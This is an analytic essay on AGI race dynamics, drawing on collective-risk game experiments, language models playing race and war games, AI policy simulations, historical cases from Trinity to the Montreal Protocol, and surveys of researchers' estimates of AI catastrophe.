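*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the basic game. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, each player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they faced a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the condition.

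A fair share of the target was €20 each.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each player's money if all pay a fair share | Expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

Prevention cost half of the players' money, so it was worth paying for only if the risk was above 50 per cent. At 10 per cent they did better on average by taking the risk, so the failures at that level don't show that people ignore unlikely catastrophes. A developer that could remove a 10 per cent risk for a hundredth of what it stood to lose would do better on average by removing it.

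The failures at 90 per cent are more troubling, because a group whose members all paid a fair share would have kept, on average, five times as much as a group that paid nothing. This condition is a stag hunt. If the other five players have paid €100 between them, the sixth does best by paying the last €20. If the others pay nothing, the sixth gains nothing by paying, because one player's €40 cannot reach the target. The groups that failed came close to the target, which left them worse off than if they had paid nothing, because players in a failed group lose what they paid and probably the rest as well.

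Students playing for tens of euros resemble governments only in the structure of their incentives, since they don't answer to voters or put lives at risk. These experiments can show which incentives make cooperation difficult, but not how often governments would cooperate.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported that cooperation collapsed when people did not know how much prevention was enough to avoid a catastrophe. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference.

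A second experiment, from 2014, shows how narrow the uncertainty has to be before people cooperate again. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Ten players each had €20 to protect and €11 to spend on prevention. Each could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive chips at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15.

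Ten groups played under each condition. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows what one more chip is worth to the person who buys it once the group's total has reached the range where the threshold might lie.

| Chips needed to avoid catastrophe | Groups that avoided it | Value of one more chip to its buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% | €15.05 for the 150th chip |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% | About €1.55 |
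| Between 140 and 160 | None | About €0.80 |
| Between 135 and 165 | None | About €0.55 |
| Between 100 and 200 | None | About €0.20 |

When the group needs exactly 150 chips to avoid catastrophe, whoever buys the last one spends €1 to save €15, so nobody gains by leaving the group one chip short. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. The buyer gets back about €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip pays each player. A €1 chip is therefore a bad purchase for the buyer, even though it is worth about €2 to the ten players together.

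Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would finish with €30 if everyone bought all 20 chips, and could expect about €20 if everyone bought only the cheap ones. But a player who skipped the expensive chips while the others bought them could expect €38. With these payoffs, buying an expensive chip is in a player's own interest only when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Consistent with this calculation, cooperation partly returned at a range of 10 but not at a range of 20.

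Uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect. If the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the chip that reaches a known threshold still saves its buyer €15 on average.

This matters for AGI because nobody knows how capable a system must be before misalignment becomes catastrophic. Developers may all agree that a dangerous level exists and keep building anyway, since each new model adds only a little to the danger and most of that danger falls on other people. Hazards that nobody has thought of give developers even less to coordinate on. Coordination may also be harder with AGI than in the laboratory game, where a generous player can make up for a stingy one, because a single reckless developer may be able to cause a catastrophe however careful the others are.

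Cooperation collapses less completely under repeated play. Dannenberg and co-workers used Milinski's six-player game, with a threshold of either €120 or an unknown amount between zero and €240. Groups paid €121 on average when they knew the threshold and €101 when they did not. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more under an uncertain threshold than under none, so a vague warning about a dangerous level may be better than no warning.

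### Early warnings and promises

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning could bring cooperation back. Their 240 participants, staff and students at the University of Western Australia, played in groups of six. Each player had 40 dollars, and everyone in a group would lose 90 per cent of what they had left if the group paid less than a threshold amount. Halfway through the game, some groups unexpectedly received better information about the threshold.

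| What players knew about the threshold | Average paid by the group | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no measurable effect, but the precise one clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. The precise warning also seemed to make catastrophe less likely, but with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 42 and 61 per cent could easily be due to chance.

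Even the groups that received the precise warning mostly contributed too little to be safe. A total of $132 would have removed the danger, which is $22 per player, compared with $20 to reach the average threshold. Only two groups in ten paid that much. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that players who each look after their own interests stop at about $125, although the group does best at $132. For AI developers, a test that could only place the danger somewhere in the next few generations of models would be more like the vague warning than the precise one.

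At the start and again halfway through, each player also proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, though neither was binding. When players knew the threshold, their proposals, pledges and payments nearly matched. When the threshold was very uncertain, they pledged less than their proposals required and then paid less than they had pledged. An AI company's promise to stop before its systems become dangerous may be weak for the same reason, even if it is sincere.

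Pledges can still be useful. Nine in ten groups reached the known threshold of $120 in this experiment, compared with half of Milinski's groups in a very similar game without pledges. The players came from different countries and the rules were not identical, so pledges may not explain the whole difference. An experiment by Tavoni and co-workers, summarised by Hurlstone and colleagues, offers a better comparison. For the first three rounds, the software made three players pay as much as possible and the other three pay nothing, so half the group was left richer. Without communication, the rich players went on paying much less than the poor ones. When players could announce what they intended to pay, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and far more groups avoided catastrophe.

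Other kinds of communication and planning help too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures. Willing players became more likely to keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, though players who never intended to contribute did not change. In another experiment, Milinski and co-workers set an intermediate target for the middle of the game, which modestly raised the chance of reaching the final target.

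When players have unequal wealth, they may also disagree about who should pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* started players with between €20 and €60 and found that they shared the burden unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that poor players contributed disproportionately. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski divided 18 players into six "countries" of three and reported that extortion did well. An extortionate player pays too little and relies on the others' fear of disaster to make them cover the gap. A leading AI developer could similarly leave its rivals to slow down or pay for safety research.

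Players can be uncertain about the timing as well as the threshold. There is less evidence about timing, but *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* supports paying early over waiting to see. Paying early has an obvious advantage when nobody knows how many rounds remain.

Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that countries should not rely on fear of crossing a threshold to enforce an agreement, because scientists may never locate the threshold precisely enough. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which threatened to restrict trade with countries that did not join. Such a penalty gives countries a definite limit even if the natural threshold remains uncertain.

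### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, adds a prize for finishing first, which climate games lack. About 340 people recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won a prize worth 100 points, or the two companies split it if they tied.

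Each unsafe choice increased the winner's risk of a setback that would wipe out all their earnings. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, which applied only to a player who chose unsafe development in every round. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose it in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. In an evolutionary model of the same game, where strategies spread if they earn more, unsafe choices fall from 98 per cent at the middle risk to 2 per cent at the highest. Real players responded far less sharply to the higher risk.

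The clearest of the other patterns Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who started unsafe also tended to stay that way. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that being ahead makes players safer, is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis, but not in another that left out players' first move.

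These patterns came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment needs to confirm them. They also don't establish cause, because each choice depended on what had happened earlier in the race. If people do copy their rivals, though, restraint can spread as well as recklessness. That would support the models in which a developer's choice depends on what it expects others to do.

The game leaves out the shared threat. A setback hurt only the company that suffered it, and only if that company had won or tied. A player who came second kept all their earnings from the rounds, however recklessly they had played. The experiment is therefore evidence about the pressure to keep up with a rival, but not about whether people would race when losing control of the technology would ruin both sides.

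### Language models as players

Researchers have started to run the same kinds of games with language models, which are much cheaper than human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in the race game and compared them with the people in the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

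People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. A computer analysis sorted the races into eleven patterns, and people showed all of them, while most models kept to a few. For example, nearly all the games played by the two Claude models fell into two patterns that began with both companies playing safe. Copies of one model could therefore be a poor substitute for a group of people, even if the averages matched exactly.

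The models' choices also changed with the wording of their instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the instructions described its executive as fond of risk, it made unsafe choices more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). Results from a single set of instructions may therefore not show how AI generally behaves in a race.

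The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but this test does not show whether they do.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used a simpler game about war. In each period, every model chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Every game with a known final period ended in conflict, which fits the argument that cooperation unravels backwards from a known last round. Without a known end, the models' written reasoning was divided between striking first as a precaution and trying to keep the peace. The models differed greatly in baseline aggression, but the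 main rule changes had similar effects on each of them. Such experiments can help researchers choose which rules to test with people. They may also help predict how AI agents would behave when given similar decisions.

### Role-playing the race to AGI

Simulation games are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but they give players more realistic choices. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and large technology companies, each trying to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. Each turn, a team divides its research effort and chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything from signing a treaty to stealing a rival's model. Teams may keep their actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and when a team deploys its most powerful AI, a dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

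*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Companies usually raced one another, and often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. Espionage was common. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing its AI system. Several teams often deployed systems on the last turn, with a separate roll to decide whether each was safe, and one unsafe system was enough for the game to end badly.

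Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one was not. No team delayed the final deployment because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Many players already knew about the dangers of AI, and some worked on them professionally. Pauses did occur in some games before anyone had reached AGI, and those games tended to end better.

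The players' refusal to wait at the end is the most striking result, but the game itself may have encouraged it. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win, and the players suffer no real harm if the game ends in catastrophe. A real company would have to consider the following year, and its staff would have to live with the consequences. But real companies also face pressure from investors and competitors, who have much more at stake than players in a game.

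The good results after an early pause are even weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote the study. If they believed that pausing made AI safer, their rules and judgements could have made it safer in the game. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They also relied partly on memory, because facilitators had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The players portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, but most of them met in Britain or the United States, so the portrayal is better evidence about the players than about China.

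*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, in which participants advised the US president. They first learned from intelligence reports that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

Participants disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. People who expected a lasting first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. In terms of the formal models,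 participants facing the same news assumed different values for L and D and chose different policies.

The scenario stated that China was racing, which settled one of the hardest questions in advance. Participants could doubt the technical claims behind the 12-month schedule, but they had no chance to see whether China would hold back if the United States did. They were also all advising the same government, so the exercise can show how American officials might argue about a race, but not how China would respond to their choice.

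## The historical record: alarms heeded, ignored and mistaken

Players in a simulation game know that nobody will die if they choose badly, but scientists and governments have made similar decisions with real lives at stake. Later evidence often shows whether their fears were justified. We can use these cases to test three claims: that experts miss hazards, that caution is usually worthwhile, and that rivals race because of false beliefs about each other.

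### Trinity: a hazard that physicists ruled out

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the first atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might set the air on fire. Nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, heating the surrounding air and spreading the reaction across the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe quickly dismissed the idea. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, took it more seriously. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his remark that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

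The fire could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained more energy from fusion than it lost. Teller, Konopinski and Marvin set out the calculation in report LA-602. Where they were unsure, they assumed the worst, for example that two nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even then, hot electrons would radiate energy away faster than fusion supplied it, and air is too transparent to hold that radiation in. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those under consideration could produce such temperatures. The physicists still wanted more research, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might release enough radioactivity to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

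The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates this report to April 1946, so the people at Trinity, the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945, must have relied on earlier calculations for reassurance. In a 1991 interview quoted by Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe said Konopinski had shown that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible".

According to a popular story, the scientists put the chance of disaster at three in a million. Clark (2001), in a mailing-list post, recalled the figure but not its source. It seems to come from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton, in which three in a million was the highest risk he would have accepted, not an estimate of the danger. As a break-even probability, it implies that destroying the world would be about 333,000 times as bad as getting the bomb would be good. With some 2.3 billion people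 alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the tens of millions who died in the war. Someone who counted future generations would have wanted a much lower limit.

Trinity is good evidence that experts can think of an outlandish hazard and investigate it properly. But the people who assessed the danger were also building the bomb, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking their work.

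### Castle Bravo: a reaction left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons, the energy of 15 million tons of TNT. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers expected 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) gives 6 megatons as the maximum they predicted.

The fuel in the Castle Bravo bomb contained two forms of lithium. About 40 per cent was lithium-6, which the designers expected to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert. In the explosion, however, neutrons turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium as well, according to The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build It*. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the designers underestimated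 how much the fuel would add to the yield. This is the usual account, but the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) cautions that exactly how the scientists went wrong remains classified.

The range of 4 to 8 megatons could allow for uncertainty about the reactions in the calculation, but not for a reaction the designers had left out. The fallout was also unexpected. Officials blamed a shift in the wind, but the National Security Archive cites a later government report that attributes it to the explosion itself, which dumped fallout nearby. About 665 islanders received excessive radiation, according to Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013). The fallout also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, although they were 14 miles outside the official danger area. The United States later made that area ten times as large.

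Konopinski and his fellow Trinity physicists wanted to rule out a disaster, so they exaggerated each danger, and many ordinary mistakes would have left their conclusion intact. Bravo's designers wanted the most likely yield, and their estimate was badly wrong because they had missed a reaction. An AI developer that wants to rule out catastrophe needs a cautious upper limit on the risk rather than a best guess, but nobody knows the mechanisms of misalignment well enough to calculate such a limit.

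### Particle colliders

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York would destroy the earth. They worried that it might make a black hole or produce strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it.

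CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, made a similar argument in 2008. It estimated that cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions on earth as about a million runs of its experiments. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot through the earth at nearly the speed of light, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough for the earth's gravity to hold it, so the earth's survival did not show that the slower kind was safe. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Astronomers can see very old stars of both kinds, so any black holes that cosmic rays create in them cannot destroy the stars quickly.

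Both laboratories relied largely on particle physicists, who had an interest in seeing the experiments go ahead. As the formula for flawed arguments implies, the chance that they made a mistake matters more than the minute probability they reported. The colliders have since run without harm, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a one-in-a-million risk would almost certainly have caused no harm either. The stars are much better evidence because they let physicists test the danger without relying on a theory of black holes alone, and AI developers have no comparable evidence.

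### How many alarms were false?

Critics of precaution say that governments often act on dangers that turn out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged examples for the European Environment Agency. They found the examples by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the risk wasn't real.

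| Hansen and Tickner's judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science was still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were a warning label on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, extra planting of maize against a crop disease, and a vaccination campaign against swine flu. The vaccination campaign was the most harmful. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and one died. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine. The campaign stopped because reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.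 By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion, and he asked for $135 million for the vaccination campaign. Ignoring side effects, the campaign would have been worth the money if it had more than about a 3.5 per cent chance of preventing losses on that scale. One adviser proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. That would have preserved option value, but other officials thought people would fall ill before the vaccine could reach them.

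Acting on an alarm that proves false can therefore still be the right decision. If developers delay many systems that each carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, about nine in ten of those delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. The delays are still worthwhile if the harm prevented in the remaining cases outweighs the losses from waiting in all of them.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their review doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because most of its 88 cases came from a few authors who opposed the regulations. It mainly shows that those authors chose poor examples. To find out how often precaution is needless, someone would have to follow up a random sample of precautionary rules. The count of false alarms also depends on the standard of proof, since 32 cases are unsettled. If all of them turned out to involve regulation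 of harmless things, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list.

The review also appeared in a report that mostly describes hazards governments ignored for too long. Another chapter, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, attributes some of the opposition to precaution to vested interests. The agency has strong examples of harmful delay. Its *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, decades before most governments restricted it. But the agency picked these cases because they held lessons about delay. For the earlier volume, its editors did invite industry to submit examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable, which is some evidence that good examples are hard to find.

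### When caution kills

Hansen and Tickner don't count the long halt in American nuclear construction as a false alarm, partly because reactors are expensive and produce dangerous waste. But a technology can be dangerous and still be safer than what replaces it, and Japan provides some evidence of this. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the country's other reactors also stopped, and electricity companies burned imported fossil fuels instead.

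Electricity prices rose most in the regions that had depended most on nuclear power. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) used these differences to estimate the effects of the higher prices. A 10 per cent price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3 per cent and made people more likely to die in freezing weather. Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,280 deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014 to the price rises. Those cities hold 28 per cent of the population, so if everyone else responded in the same way, more than 4,500 people died across the country because of the higher prices.

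Neidell and colleagues cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projection of 130 from radiation. In a 2019 version of their paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, they concluded that stopping nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. But closing the other reactors could not undo the accident, so it is better to compare the deaths the shutdown contributed to with the deaths it prevented.

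They estimate that higher prices killed about 1,100 people a year nationally. The shutdown would have had to prevent another accident as deadly as Fukushima roughly every 15 months to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If the next accident might have killed 100,000 people, removing a yearly risk of about 1.1 per cent would have been enough. Even without counting deaths from fossil fuel air pollution, the shutdown therefore looks like a serious mistake unless a far worse accident was fairly likely.

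Japan's experience is strong evidence against assuming that stopping is the safe option. It is less relevant to a short delay of AGI, because nobody yet depends on AGI for essentials such as heating. A government that switched off AI systems already running hospitals or power grids would face a problem much more like Japan's.

### Two races and the beliefs behind them

The American atomic bomb project began as a race against Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. But by 1942 the German army no longer expected to have a bomb in time to use it in the war, and research continued only on a small scale. An Allied intelligence mission found good evidence of this in captured papers in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project around then because the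 reason for it no longer existed. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

The original fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany had excellent physicists, and losing the race to Hitler could have been disastrous, so waiting for proof would have been dangerous. It is harder to defend continuing the Manhattan Project almost unchanged after that fear had faded. The project shows that a race begun out of fear of a rival can continue for other reasons, since by then the United States was planning to use the bomb against Japan and many scientists wanted to finish what they had started.

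The belief that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, which Americans called the missile gap, also outlasted the evidence for it. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy satellites began returning useful photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The United States nevertheless went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly because the United States was ahead in long-range missiles.

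Governments underestimate rivals too. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. History supports the claim that leaders misjudge their rivals, but not that they always exaggerate the threat.

Even well-informed rivals may keep racing because each expects the other to cheat. After Castle Bravo, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea in a memorandum since published by the National Security Archive. They believed the United States was ahead and feared that the Soviet Union would break an agreement to catch up. In 1963 the two countries and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They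 went on testing underground, where detection was harder.

### Two treaties and how countries checked them

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The best known are CFCs, which chemists introduced as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning about CFCs to 1974, more than 40 years after companies began selling them, which makes them an example of a hazard that experts missed.

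Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals, and no international inspectors visit factories. But scientists can check the reports by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. The next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Countries also had less reason to cheat than they would in a race to AGI, because substitutes were affordable and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for them.

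The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the illegal programme in 1992.

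The United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet programme shows that one side's restraint may not persuade the other. But a country that lost a race to AGI might suffer in a way the United States did not. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union gained no lasting dominance from its biological weapons.

Verifying limits on AGI would be more like verifying a ban on biological weapons than a ban on CFCs. A laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much of the same equipment, so inspectors have difficulty telling permitted work from prohibited work, as they would with AI. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, though, because they use so much electricity.

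### What survivors can't count

People usually choose historical cases to support an argument. Someone who fears a race will mention the missile gap, and someone who fears falling behind can answer with the Soviet bomb of 1949. Successful precautions are also easy to overlook, because nobody can say which epidemic a safety rule prevented. The harm a rule does can be just as hard to see, since nobody knows whose life a useful drug would have saved if the rule hadn't kept it off the market.

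Extinction biases the historical record in a way that choosing cases carefully can't correct. Suppose that on each of 1,000 planets, people conduct ten dangerous experiments. If each experiment has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on the planet, people on about 349 planets will survive all ten (0.9¹⁰). If the risk is only 1 per cent, people on about 904 will survive. In both cases, historians on the surviving planets will report ten experiments and no extinctions.

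Philosophers disagree about whether the historian's own survival is evidence about the level of risk. A prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably suspect that the shooters meant to miss, even though she could never have observed her own death. By the same reasoning, the historian's survival favours the 1 per cent risk over the 10 per cent risk by 904 to 349, or about 2.6 to 1. Those who think that survivors must take their own existence for granted would say that it favours neither.

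Evidence that doesn't depend on our survival avoids this dispute. People would still be here if black holes made by cosmic rays had destroyed distant white dwarfs, so the age of those stars counts against dangerous black holes in a way that the age of the earth may not. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the date of the earth's formation in a similar way. If natural disasters often destroyed whole planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before many such disasters. The earth formed rather late, so they concluded that such a disaster probably strikes a given planet less than once in a billion years.

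Their result covers natural dangers that have existed for billions of years and cannot be extended to a new technology. For AGI, smaller failures are more useful evidence because people survive to study them. Castle Bravo's designers could correct their treatment of lithium-7 only because the mistake had not killed them. An AI developer can learn more about q from a record of near misses than from the absence of a catastrophe so far.

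## Surveys and forecasts: how likely people think catastrophe is

Most published values of q come from asking people to estimate it, because a near miss can show that an AI system is dangerous but not how often that kind of danger would end in catastrophe.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The 5 per cent figure that Bengio cites comes from its 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, about 15 per cent of those contacted. In the main question on extinction, respondents estimated the likelihood of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per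 cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.

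A quarter of the researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. The commentator Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders cannot defer to the experts as they would on a settled question.

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. About half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to think so, the share among everyone contacted would still be about 28 per cent. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work.

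A sample of volunteers can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a Harvard event asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question. The mean answer before the event began was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. People who choose to spend an evening on AI and extinction are likely to be unusually worried about it.

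### Why the wording changes the answer

In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave different respondents different versions of the extinction question. They also asked nearly everyone to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
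|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 5% | 9.0% |

The median in the third row should not be higher than the one in the first. Losing control of an AI that then kills everyone is one way AI advances could cause extinction, and the first row also covers others, such as someone deliberately using AI to wipe out humanity. Yet the narrower event got a median twice as high, probably because its wording brought a particular story to mind.

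The last row comes closest to q, since it assumes that something like AGI exists. Its mean is also the lowest, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100 per cent between good and bad outcomes.

Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme example from a study by Karger and co-workers, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower figures. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, but the way a question is asked can affect their answers too. In the same 2023 survey, they gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

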